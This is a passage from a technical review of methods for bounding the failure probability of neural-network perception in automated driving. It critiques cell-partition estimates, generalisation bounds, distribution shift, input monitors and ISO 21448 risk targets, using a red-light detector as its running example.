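5. Within a cell, all inputs are equally likely.
6. The estimates of all cell probabilities and failure rates are independent of each other.
7. For images, where the engineers evaluate only a sample of regions, the choice of that sample is the main source of uncertainty, so the errors in the individual estimates are negligible.

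The researchers concede that several of these assumptions are hard to justify. Developers often collect training data in equal amounts per class, which violates assumption 2. The researchers call assumption 4 strong, because a network may do worse than chance in some regions, and suggest that people could label such regions. They defend assumption 6 as common in reliability models that use partitions and necessary to keep the mathematics manageable.

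In the two-dimensional example, assumption 6 makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The bumps in step 2 have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is 50 cell widths. Neighbouring cells get their probabilities from almost the same bumps, so their errors rise and fall together instead of cancelling. If 1,000 cells contributed equally and their errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the total would be about 32 times what the formula gives.

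### The two-dimensional results

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on two synthetic datasets, one with few points and one with many. The table shows their figures, with a recalculated bound in the last column.

| Dataset | Test error | Estimate of p | Published "variance" | Published 97.5% bound | Bound if that column is a variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
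| Sparse synthetic | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Dense synthetic | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

The published bounds follow from the formula only if the "variance" column contains standard deviations. For the Siemens example, 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 is 0.004899. If 0.000004 is a variance, its square root is 0.002, and the bound is 0.0088, almost twice the published value. The same discrepancy appears in the other two rows.

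On either reading, the bound for the Siemens example is far below the test error of 1.8%, but under assumption 2 the test error is an unbiased estimate of p. Even if the test set had only 1,000 points, and so 18 errors, a network with a true failure probability of 0.49% would make 18 or more errors in fewer than one such test set in 100,000. The published bound of 0.4899% is therefore very probably false. If the test set had 10,000 points and 180 errors, counting errors would give an upper bound on p of about 2.0% at 95% confidence.

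Dong and colleagues interpret the low figures as a sign that the network is robust. They also calculate the unweighted average of the failure rates over all cells, which is 0.298% for the Siemens example. The weighted estimate is higher because the errors cluster near the class boundary in the middle of the square, where data points are common. They see the weighted estimate as a middle point between this average and the test error.

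The vote in cells without data is a more convincing explanation. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, that answer wins the vote and the estimated failure rate is zero. The method registers a failure in such a cell only if the network's class boundary passes through it.

A simple case shows that such a count depends little on the true error. Suppose no cell contained data and the network's boundary ran straight down the square. It would cross 250 cells. Averaged over all positions of the boundary, the smaller side of a crossed cell would contain a quarter of the cell's points. The plain average would then be 250 × 0.25 / 62,500 = 0.1%, wherever the true boundary was. With cells half as wide, it would be 0.05%. A boundary about three times as long would produce the published average of 0.298%.

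The network also had a training error of 0.05%, 36 times lower than its test error. It is therefore right in most cells that contain training points, and many of its errors on new points probably fall in cells without data. The results for the synthetic datasets fit this explanation, since the estimate is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse dataset and two-thirds of it for the dense one.

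Step 2 may lower the estimate further, because bumps near an edge extend beyond the square and the published formula for a cell's probability does not correct for this. For evenly spread points, about 29% of the probability would lie outside the square.

The engineers can repair the method by treating cells without data as uncovered. They would add up only the labelled cells, estimate the total probability of the rest, and use new labelled points to bound the failure rate there. The estimate would then rest on labelled data instead of the vote, but people would have to do the labelling that the vote was meant to avoid.

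### Extending the cells to images

For images, Zhao and colleagues evaluated the most probable cells of the compressed space described earlier, with these results:

| Dataset | Test error | Plain average over evaluated cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Here the estimates are higher than the test errors, the reverse of the two-dimensional case. Sampling from norm balls adds random noise to every image, and the network makes more mistakes on noisy images than on clean ones, so the result does not estimate p for an ordinary camera. If the engineers count all unevaluated cells as failures, evaluating cells that hold 99% of the probability can never show that p is below 1%. Zhao and colleagues also suggest giving the unevaluated cells the average failure rate of the evaluated ones. This assumes that rare images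 are no harder than common ones, which is doubtful for a camera in bad weather.

Dong and colleagues changed the procedure. They compress every image in the dataset, estimate the density at each compressed point, and decompress the point into a clean picture with a norm ball around it. Then they pick k of these balls at random, estimate the failure rate q_i in each by multilevel splitting, and calculate a weighted average, where the weight w_i is the estimated density:

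p ≈ (w_1 · q_1 + … + w_k · q_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k).

The weights count common images twice. If the dataset is a random sample from the input distribution, common kinds of image already appear in it more often, and picking balls at random preserves their share. Multiplying by the density then increases their share again. Suppose 90% of images are of a common kind with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are of a rare kind with a failure rate of 20%, spread over an equally large part of the compressed space. The true failure probability is 2.9%. The common kind is nine times as dense, so the weighted average is (0.9 × 9 × 1% + 0.1 × 1 × 20%) / (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.2%.

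Under assumption 2, the right figure is the plain average, which Dong and colleagues report only for comparison. For their ordinary MNIST network, the weighted estimates were much lower than the plain average. Dong and colleagues attribute this to very uneven weights, but the double counting would also produce it. On CIFAR-10, where the density was flatter, the two figures were close.

Uneven weights also make the variance formula underestimate the variance, because it divides by k − 1 as if every ball counted equally. If a tenth of the balls carried nearly all the weight, the effective sample size would be about k/10, and the standard deviation would be about three times the stated one.

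The balls are large, letting each value change by up to 76 brightness levels for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-10. In effect, the method measures tower robustness (accuracy under random noise) on images that the compression has slightly blurred.

Certificates contribute almost nothing at this size. Dong and colleagues suggest that a proof for part of a cell could replace sampling if the rest of the cell is counted as failing. In two dimensions, a verified square half as wide as the cell leaves 75% of the cell unproved. In a CIFAR-10 ball of radius 0.100, a certificate at 2/255 covers about one part in 10^3,396, so counting the rest as failing gives a failure rate of essentially 1.

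The researchers also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training against adversarial changes lowered the estimated failure probability on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and for the underwater vehicle. For the wheeled robot, it reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a drop that a robustness score alone would not have shown. The researchers warn that such a large loss of accuracy can make the system less reliable overall.

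### Partition bounds from learning theory

Learning theorists have also divided the input space into cells, to bound how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. This is the problem of generalisation. In work from 2010 and 2012, Xu and Mannor considered K cells such that the network's loss at a training point differs by at most ε from its loss anywhere else in the same cell. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then with probability at least 1 − δ

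p ≤ training error + ε + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training points. Certificates could supply ε. If the network is provably right throughout every cell that contains a training point, ε is 0.

The proof replaces each unknown cell probability with the share of training points in that cell, and the square root bounds the sum of the resulting errors over all K cells. The cell method of Zhao and colleagues has the same uncertainty about the cell probabilities but assumes that the errors are independent, which the bound by Xu and Mannor does not require.

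Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced K with T, the number of cells that contain at least one training point. K then appears only inside a logarithm, and the square root becomes

(√2 + 1) · √(T ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n.

They also proved a sharper version that uses the failure rate of each occupied cell and the highest failure rate in any empty cell. This version still requires a value for the empty cells, which is 1 when there is no evidence about them.

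For 62,500 cells, 10,000 points and 95% confidence, the bounds add the following amounts to the training error:

| Bound | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| Xu and Mannor | 2.94 |
| Kawaguchi and colleagues, points spread evenly over the square | about 36 |
| Sharper version, no failures in occupied cells, empty cells unknown | about 31 |

A failure probability can't exceed 1, so all three bounds are uninformative. The newer ones are worse here because evenly spread points would occupy about 9,240 cells, nearly one per point. The second bound drops below 1 only if all 10,000 points fall into 72 cells or fewer. The engineers would need about 870 million points for Xu and Mannor's bound to add just 0.01.

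The refinement helps when the data cluster. Kawaguchi and colleagues used a random projection to compress images to three numbers, then divided the projected space into 100 cells. Fewer than 30 cells contained any of the roughly 60,000 training images. With 30 occupied cells, the formula would add about 0.16. But each occupied cell contains very different images, and ε equals 1 if the network gets a training image right and any other image in the same cell wrong.

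Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, prove that this problem persists even for the best possible classifier if the classes overlap. They computed the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues for 20 ImageNet networks with 10,000 cells and got values between 1.34 and 1.53. Replacing the worst ε with a weighted average of each cell's worst value made almost no difference. Using each cell's average change in loss lowered the bounds to between 0.55 and 0.92, and using each cell's average loss lowered them to between 0.44 and 0.63. The networks' test errors were between 16% and 30%. These two tighter versions contain quantities that nobody can compute exactly, so the researchers approximated them with 50,000 validation images.

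*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) gives a version that requires only the training data and a partition chosen independently of that data. It uses 200 cells and divides the permitted 5% into 4% for one part of the proof and 1% for the other. For 30 ImageNet networks with about 1.3 million training images, every bound was below 100%. One of the best was about 30%, for a network with a test error of 20%.

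These bounds contain little information about individual networks. With the best partition, the bound for most of the networks is the training error plus 26.5 percentage points, because the added amount depends only on the data and the cells. Than and Phan estimate that with a suitable number of cells, the added amount falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Below about 10,000 samples, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

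For the network with a 20% test error, counting errors on the 50,000 validation images would put the failure probability below about 20.7% at 95% confidence. The partition bound is useful when no held-out images exist, but an engineer who has them has no reason to prefer it.

### Using fewer, larger groups

The partition bounds become so loose because they account for the probability of every cell separately. Bounding p rarely requires that much detail. If a verifier has proved the answer right in 50,000 of the 62,500 cells, the engineers only need the total probability of those cells. They can estimate it to within about one percentage point from 10,000 fresh inputs, regardless of how many cells the proved set contains.

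The engineers can divide the remaining inputs into a few groups and test each one separately. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for systems of several language-model agents, grouping inputs of similar difficulty based on features such as task type and available evidence. For the red-light network, the groups might be clear images without a certificate, images with haze or low sun, and images where the lamp covers only a few pixels. Each group adds its probability times its failure rate to p, so the engineers can direct most of their tests at the group whose contribution is largest or least certain.

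## The input distribution and what happens when it is wrong

Each group in that sum needs a probability, and the ODD doesn't include one. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define an ODD for the object detector of an automated parking system. Their table divides rain into three bands, with heavy rain starting at 0.77 centimetres per hour, and fog into five, with visibility below 60 metres in the densest. There are similar bands for light, snow and speed, but no figures for how often a car will meet any of these conditions.

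Suppose the red-light network gets 0.5% of images wrong in clear weather and 5% in heavy rain. If 2% of a car's images come from heavy rain, its failure probability per input is 0.59%. For a car with 20% of its images from heavy rain, it is 1.4%, although both cars stay inside the same ODD. Coverage by probability and the abstention rate also depend on these shares, but a proof for every input in the domain, such as Tiler's, does not.

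### Where the probabilities can come from

Fleet recordings are the most direct source, because engineers can count how often each condition occurs without labelling the errors. But the recordings come from past routes, seasons and cameras, and they also depend on how the car drives. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each recorded scene as the joint result of the surroundings and the driving software. A version that brakes earlier will record traffic lights from different distances, so a software update can change the input distribution even if the roads stay the same.

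Kernel density estimates, like the one Dong and colleagues fit to compressed images, also give some probability to inputs that nobody recorded. The amount depends heavily on the width of the bump placed on each data point. With a single feature and bell-shaped bumps, the density five widths from a lone data point is about four millionths of its peak. Halving the width lowers the density at the same distance by a further factor of about 10^16. The estimated density of rare inputs therefore mostly reflects the chosen width. The estimate also misses any detail that the compression discards, which might include a faint lamp.

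Scenario statistics count types of traffic situation instead of images. Lu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi trained a network to summarise each road-test scene in 64 numbers, and sorted scenes in which another vehicle cuts in into 27 groups. The distribution of events over these groups in one month had a correlation of 0.76 with a separately collected record of issues over a year, so the groups seem to capture something stable. However, the network's inputs are the positions, speeds and sizes of road users and the layout of the road. Low sun or a dirty lens could change every camera image without changing any of these inputs.

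Generators can produce as many images as the engineers want, but how often a condition such as fog appears in them depends on the training data or on someone's settings. Generating a million images therefore adds no information about how often fog occurs in real driving. Lu and colleagues also note that replaying a recording becomes unrealistic once the tested car leaves the recorded path, because the other road users do not react to it.

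### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

When nobody can write down the ODD in advance, engineers can try to reconstruct it from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this with kernels. Each recorded state gets a bump, and its value at a new state x is an affinity between 0 and 1. The method combines the affinities from all N recorded states:

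α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) · (1 − α_2(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

For example, if two recorded states give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using held-out states so that the method wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of them, such as 10%. Bumps are wider where recorded states lie close together. If engineers also have states known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks nearby bumps until the affinities of these states fall below a set limit.

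They tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose true ODDs are known. The vertical part is VerticalCAS, from the coverage study described earlier.

| System | Recorded states used | Share of test states inside the true ODD | Share of accepted states inside the true ODD | Share of the true ODD's test states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
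| Vertical | 622,110 | 78.9% | over 99% | 59.2% |
| Horizontal | 385,925 | 73.8% | over 99% | 46.1% |

The method rarely accepts a state outside the ODD, but it rejects about half of the test states inside it, because the recordings contain no states near them. In another experiment, the researchers removed a region from the vertical ODD. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given examples from the removed region.

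The result is still a set of conditions without frequencies, because the method merges repeated visits to the same state before placing the bumps. A state recorded 10,000 times counts the same as one recorded once. The 10% exclusion rate is a probability, but it applies only if future states come from the same source as the held-out ones. Christensen and colleagues did not test what happens if the source changes. They caution that the region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, so a dangerous condition in the recordings remains inside the ODD.

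### Four faults and their effect on the red-light figures

A dataset with equal numbers of images per class distorts the average error if the classes are not equally common on the road. Suppose half of the engineers' 10,000 images showed red lights, and the network made 20 errors on those and 80 on the rest. The test error is 1%, with an upper bound of about 1.2%. If only 20% of the images on the road show a red light, the expected failure probability is 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.6% = 1.36%, which exceeds the bound. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting such datasets by weighting the data, adding synthetic images or using expert knowledge. Here, weighting each class by its frequency on the road would give an upper bound of about 1.6%, if the images within each class are representative.

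Counting video frames as independent can have a much larger effect. Suppose the engineers film 100 approaches to a traffic light, take 100 frames from each and find no errors. If they treat these as 10,000 independent images, their upper bound on the failure probability is 0.03%. But if the network gets either every frame of an approach right or every frame wrong, they have only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. For weaker dependence, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 920 independent images, and the bound is roughly 0.33%. The engineers cannot estimate ρ from a sample without errors, so the cautious choice is to count each approach as one trial.

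Keeping one random frame per approach removes this dependence but hides how long errors last. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while its detector sometimes missed it. The length of the detection gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did.

The overall failure rate can also be low even if the network fails often in a rare condition. If that condition makes up a share s of all images, an overall bound p only limits the failure rate within it to p/s. Suppose 2% of the red-light images have low sun. With an overall bound of 1.2%, the failure rate in low sun could still be as high as 60%. If all 100 observed errors came from the 200 low-sun images, the network would be wrong on half of them, and a driver who commutes towards the setting sun would meet these failures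 nearly every day.

Finally, the input distribution can change after release. Suppose 10% of the test images were taken at night, and the error rate was 4% on those and 0.67% on daytime images, or 1% overall. If a taxi company buys the cars and half of its images come from night shifts, the failure probability rises to 2.3% with the same network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists several kinds of change, including a change of task. For example, a cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same hospital encounter different inputs. A closed bridge may also send a car on an unplanned route through a tunnel.

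### A separate bound for each condition

Engineers can avoid estimating how common each condition is by bounding the failure rate in each one. If every condition has a failure rate below q, the overall rate is below q for any mixture of them. The taxi company could then change its hours without invalidating the claim. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception components, includes claims that bound the misperception rate separately for each condition.

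The cost is a much larger sample. To show that every failure rate is below 0.1%, with the permitted 5% error shared among the conditions, the engineers need the following numbers of independent images without a single failure:

| Conditions | Images per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,300 | 53,000 |
| 100 | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 1,350 | 10,200 | 13.8 million |

The last row covers every combination of the light, rain, fog, snow and speed bands in the parking example, including some that are impossible. The number of images needed per condition grows slowly, but finding those images is harder. If a combination occurs in one image out of 100,000, the fleet has to record about a billion images to collect 10,200 images of that combination, unless the engineers deliberately seek out those conditions.

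Separate bounds for each condition still partly depend on the input distribution, because each one assumes that the sampled images are representative of its condition. Heavy rain in a city with small, old traffic lights could be harder for the network than the heavy rain in the sample.

### Bounds that allow for a shift

If the engineers can limit how far the road differs from the test, they can add that difference to the bound. The usual measure is the total variation distance, L. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, taken over all events. One such event is "the network gets this image wrong", so

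p on the road ≤ p in the test + L.

For the taxi company, L is 0.4 because the share of night images rises from 10% to 50%. The formula therefore only guarantees a failure probability below 41%, while the actual probability is 2.3%. This is because the guarantee must hold even if the network is wrong on every image that became more common. When the failure probability is small, even a slight shift accounts for most of the bound. With L = 0.01, a test bound of 10^−4 becomes 0.0101, which is 101 times as large.

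Blohm and colleagues extend their guarantee about confident answers in the same way. Without a shift, the probability that a confident answer has a smaller radius than stated is below ε / p_min. With a shift of at most L, it is below

(ε + L) / (p_min − L).

The numerator grows because unstable confident answers may be more common on the road by up to L. The denominator shrinks because confident answers as a whole may be rarer by up to L. With ε = 10^−4 and p_min = 0.01, the settings for the attack-based experiments, the bound changes as follows:

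| L | (ε + L) / (p_min − L) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 / 0.0100 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 / 0.0090 | 12% |
| 0.002 | 0.0021 / 0.0080 | 26% |
| 0.005 | 0.0051 / 0.0050 | over 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 / 0 | none |

The guarantee is already vacuous at L = 0.00495. At L = 0.01, confident answers might never occur on the road, so a probability conditioned on them could be undefined. A larger p_min helps, but it restricts the guarantee to lower confidence thresholds, where the stated radii are smaller.

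Total variation also counts harmless differences. If a new camera always sets one corner pixel to black and the old one never did, L between the two image distributions is 1, even if the network ignores that pixel. Blohm and colleagues' proof needs only the distance between the two cameras' distributions of confidence and radius, which can be much smaller. But engineers would have to compute radii for images from the road to measure it.

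### How large the shift is in road tests

Lu and colleagues estimated L from real road tests by training a classifier to tell which of two datasets a scene came from. They kept the driving software fixed, so the differences came mainly from the surroundings. With equal numbers of scenes from each dataset, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of 1/2 + L/2.

| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | Estimated L |
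|---|---|---|
| Different weeks, same region | 53.3% | 0.067 |
| Different regions, same week | 66.5% | 0.330 |

Some of the weekly differences had identifiable causes, such as routes with more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary roadworks. Even the weekly figure is more than 13 times the shift that makes Blohm and colleagues' guarantee vacuous, though the two aren't directly comparable because one measures a shift in traffic scenes and the other a shift in confidence and radius.

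The estimates are also lower bounds, apart from sampling error, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed. The formulas need an upper bound on L, which a test that finds no difference does not provide. Small shifts are hard to detect. Distinguishing L = 10^−4 from zero requires telling an accuracy of 50.005% from 50%, which takes roughly 270 million test scenes.

Correcting for a known shift is more practical. Lu and colleagues find the kinds of scene whose share has changed and weight the old results by the new share divided by the old one. In the taxi example, each night image would count 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times and each daytime image 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 times, which gives the correct 2.3%. With this method, they used the first of three separate weeks of road tests to predict the rate of uncomfortable driving in the other two, with errors of 0.96% and 0.50% of the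 true rates.

This correction requires that every kind of scene on the road also occurs in the old data, and that the average result for each kind has not changed. Night images from a city with unfamiliar traffic lights would violate the second condition. The outcome also depends on how the network summarises scenes. When it used 128 numbers per scene instead of 64, the method found no local differences to correct, although the classifier still detected an overall shift. When the two datasets differ strongly, as the regions did, the method reports the shift without trying to locate it.

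### Monitors for leaving the domain

A monitor in the car can check whether the current input belongs to the domain. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) test such monitors in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They use a large pretrained image network to convert the training images into features, then fit a probability density to those features. A new image with low density triggers an alarm. They set the alarm threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. One of their best combinations of network and density model missed 2% of real night images, 4% of snow images, 8% of fog images and 35% of rain images. The same monitor caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens, so a test with only synthetic rain would have overstated how well it detects real rain.

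Images outside the ODD that the monitor misses add directly to the failure bound. Suppose the ODD excludes rain, but 1% of images show it and the monitor misses 35% of those. Then 0.35% of all images are outside the ODD and raise no alarm, and nothing limits the network's failure rate on them. They could increase the failure probability by as much as 0.0035, which is 3,500 times a target of 10^−6. The monitor would also raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary images.

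An image that looks familiar is not necessarily easy for the network. Keser and colleagues used their monitor to filter Indian street scenes for networks trained on German scenes to assign each pixel to a class. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images modestly raised one network's average overlap between predicted and true areas, from 43.6% to 49.4%.

Other monitors measure the ODD's own parameters, such as rain intensity or speed. Ryan and McDermid's objection applies to them, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also notes the mismatch between such limits and the network's data. The sensors can also be wrong. For automated trucks, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) suggests tracking after release how often the system fails to detect snowfall, because a truck that misses the snow will not start the manoeuvre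 that brings it to a safe stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that if something fails while a vehicle is outside its ODD and has not detected this, it may be a matter of luck whether it can still stop safely. Near the boundary, a vehicle might cross in and out many times without detecting it.

Judging images one at a time cannot reveal a change in their proportions. The taxi company's night images would all look familiar, even though their share had risen fivefold. The manufacturer has to count how often each condition occurs across the fleet to notice the change. Dong and colleagues propose updating the estimated distribution continuously from operational data and adding a detector for sudden changes.

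*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a system that monitors for scenes that did not occur in development or testing. It records data automatically when it starts a safety measure. These recordings are valuable for finding new failures, but unusual scenes are far more common in them than in ordinary driving. Adding the recordings to the fleet sample without weights biases the estimated distribution again.

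## Turning a per-image probability into an ISO 21448 figure

The red-light engineers have a bound of 0.012 on the failure probability per image, for images that follow the input distribution. ISO 21448 is about harm to people, and manufacturers who set numerical limits under it usually state them per hour or per kilometre. To convert the per-image bound into a rate of harm per hour or kilometre, the engineers need to know how often the car meets a red light, how many images of each light the network receives, how correlated its errors on those images are, and how often missing a light leads to an injury.

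### Residual risk in the standard

In the standard's model, harm is the end of a causal chain. A triggering condition causes hazardous behaviour, which creates a hazard, and the hazard injures someone if the circumstances are unfavourable. In one ISO example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the braking is the hazardous behaviour. A vehicle following closely could then hit the braking car from behind.

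Under clause 6, engineers list the hazards and assess whether people can generally control each one and whether it could injure anyone. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), engineers can drop a hazardous behaviour only if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. This decision does not depend on how often the situation occurs.

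*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. If the perception software wrongly concludes that the car is inside its ODD, the function may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electronics, this hazard got the lowest rating, which brings no special safety requirements. ISO 21448 still required an assessment of residual risk, because the hazard could cause severe injuries and drivers could not always control it.

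For the hazards that remain, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion. The standard lists four rationales for choosing one:

- GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"): the new system is at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in use.
- Positive risk balance: the system prevents more harm than it causes, usually in comparison with human drivers.
- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"): the manufacturer keeps reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.
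- MEM ("minimal endogenous mortality"): the system adds only a little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

Clause 9 covers the strategy for showing that the system meets the criterion, including validation targets such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Clauses 10 and 11 separate known scenarios from unknown ones. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), manufacturers aim to reduce the probability that known hazardous scenarios cause hazardous behaviour, and to use verification and validation to reduce the probability for unknown ones to an acceptable level.

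Certificates around collected images are evidence about known scenarios. A random sample of images from the road is also evidence about unknown scenarios, because conditions nobody thought of appear in a large enough sample about as often as they do on the road.

ISO 21448 does not require a manufacturer to calculate anything. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that the standard's mandatory clauses 6, 7 and 9 all allow a purely qualitative evaluation of risk. For example, a manufacturer may compare an unwanted steering correction with the effect of a gust of wind. The formulas are in Annex C, which is for information only. However, Putze and colleagues point out that a limit on the probability of harm, which the four rationales encourage, forces the manufacturer to quantify the risk.

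### The annex formulas

The first formula starts from an accepted rate of harm, A, such as one serious injury per so many hours. Engineers divide it into four factors:

A = R · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C).

R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour (HB). The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs where it can cause harm (E), that nobody then controls the situation (C), and that the result is as severe as the criterion specifies (S). Solving for R gives the tolerable rate of the behaviour, which is higher than A because most instances harm nobody.

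The second formula gives the distance or time that the car has to cover without showing the behaviour:

τ = −ln(α) / R.

If the behaviour occurs independently at rate R, the probability of seeing none over a distance τ is e^(−Rτ). The formula sets this probability equal to α, the permitted error, so 95% confidence means α = 0.05. Betschinske and colleagues also use this convention, but Putze and colleagues and the annex use α for the confidence itself and write −ln(1 − α) instead of −ln α. Confusing the two conventions at 95% confidence gives a distance of 0.05/R instead of 3/R, about 58 times too short.

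The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the example in its annex uses 67%, which gives τ = 1.1/R. At 99% confidence, τ is 4.6/R.

The annex limits unintended emergency braking to the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose drivers in a country cover 700 billion kilometres a year and cause 100,000 such collisions, or one per 7 million kilometres. The test fleet would then have to drive 21 million kilometres without unintended braking to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. The distances are far longer for fatal accidents. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) start from one death per 250 million kilometres on German roads in 2019. They assume that people would expect an automated car to be at least ten times safer, and that perception errors may use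 up at most half of the permitted risk. Under these assumptions, the least demanding they consider, a test fleet would have to drive 15 billion kilometres without failure.

The third formula splits the hazardous behaviour:

R = (rate of the trigger) · P(HB|trigger).

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a car may have at most one collision per 100,000 kilometres. If road statistics show fewer than one stationary obstacle per 100 kilometres, and tests show that the car misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, the product of these two bounds meets the target. If the bounds may be wrong with probabilities α1 and α2, their product holds with confidence of at least 1 − (α1 + α2).

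The split reduces the testing needed when the trigger is rare. For a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues allow one obstacle per 1,000 kilometres and one miss per 1,000 obstacles. If the true values are half these limits, about 15,900 perception samples and 26,500 kilometres of obstacle counts give each of the two tests an 80% chance of succeeding, at 90% confidence overall. A road test without the split would need 2.3 million collision-free kilometres.

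### Where the network's failure probability belongs

Everything the engineers have learned about the red-light network belongs in the factor P(HB|trigger). Certificates, coverage and sampled error rates describe what the network does when a red light appears, but not how often red lights appear, how much cross traffic there is or how badly a collision would injure people.

The certificates' main benefit, protection against an attacker who alters images, may not count towards an ISO 21448 figure, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO assigns those to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Protection against sensor noise is relevant, since ISO 21448 names a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour.

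Invented values for the other factors show how strict the requirement on the network becomes:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepted rate of serious injuries from missed red lights | 10^−8 per hour |
| Probability that someone is in the car's path after a miss | 0.1 |
| Probability that nobody then prevents the collision | 0.2 |
| Probability that the collision causes a serious injury | 0.5 |
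| Tolerable misses | 10^−6 per hour |
| Red lights | 10 per hour |
| Tolerable misses per approach to a red light | 10^−7 |
| Failure-free approaches needed at 95% confidence | 30 million |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.01, which raises the tolerable rate from 10^−8 injuries to 10^−6 misses per hour. Dividing by ten red lights per hour gives 10^−7 misses per approach. The zero-failure rule then requires 30 million approaches, or 3 million hours of driving, the same as the second formula gives without the split. Red lights are so common that splitting off the trigger saves no driving unless engineers can collect approaches faster than by ordinary driving, for example from recordings of a large fleet.

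The bound of 0.012 counts both kinds of error over all images, but the third formula requires the miss rate among images that show a red light. In the earlier example with 20 misses among 5,000 red-light images, that rate is below about 0.6%. If only 2,000 images showed red lights and all 100 errors were misses, the estimate would be 5%. If we take 0.012 as a middle value and assume that a miss on one image means running the light, the car would run 0.12 red lights an hour, or about one every eight hours of driving, which is 120,000 times the tolerable rate.

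### Joining the images of one approach

A car receives many images of each light, and a single correct one may be enough to stop it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues analyse a car of this kind. It starts braking as soon as its estimated distance to an obstacle falls below a threshold, which is longer than the braking distance. While the car covers the stretch between the two, it makes k separate distance estimates. It collides only if all k are too long, so

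P(collision) ≤ the smallest of the k error probabilities.

This bound holds however the errors depend on each other. It is exact in the worst case, where the network is wrong on every image whenever it is wrong on the most reliable one. If the errors were independent, the probability that all k images are wrong would be the product of their individual error probabilities.

If the red-light network's misses were independent, with a probability of 0.012 per image, it would miss the light in four images in a row with a probability of 2 × 10^−8, which is below the limit of 10^−7. A camera that records 30 images a second takes four of them in about an eighth of a second. With full dependence, the probability remains 0.012 however many images the network processes. Low sun that washes out a lamp in one image will still wash it out an eighth of a second later, so full dependence is much closer to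 the truth for neighbouring images.

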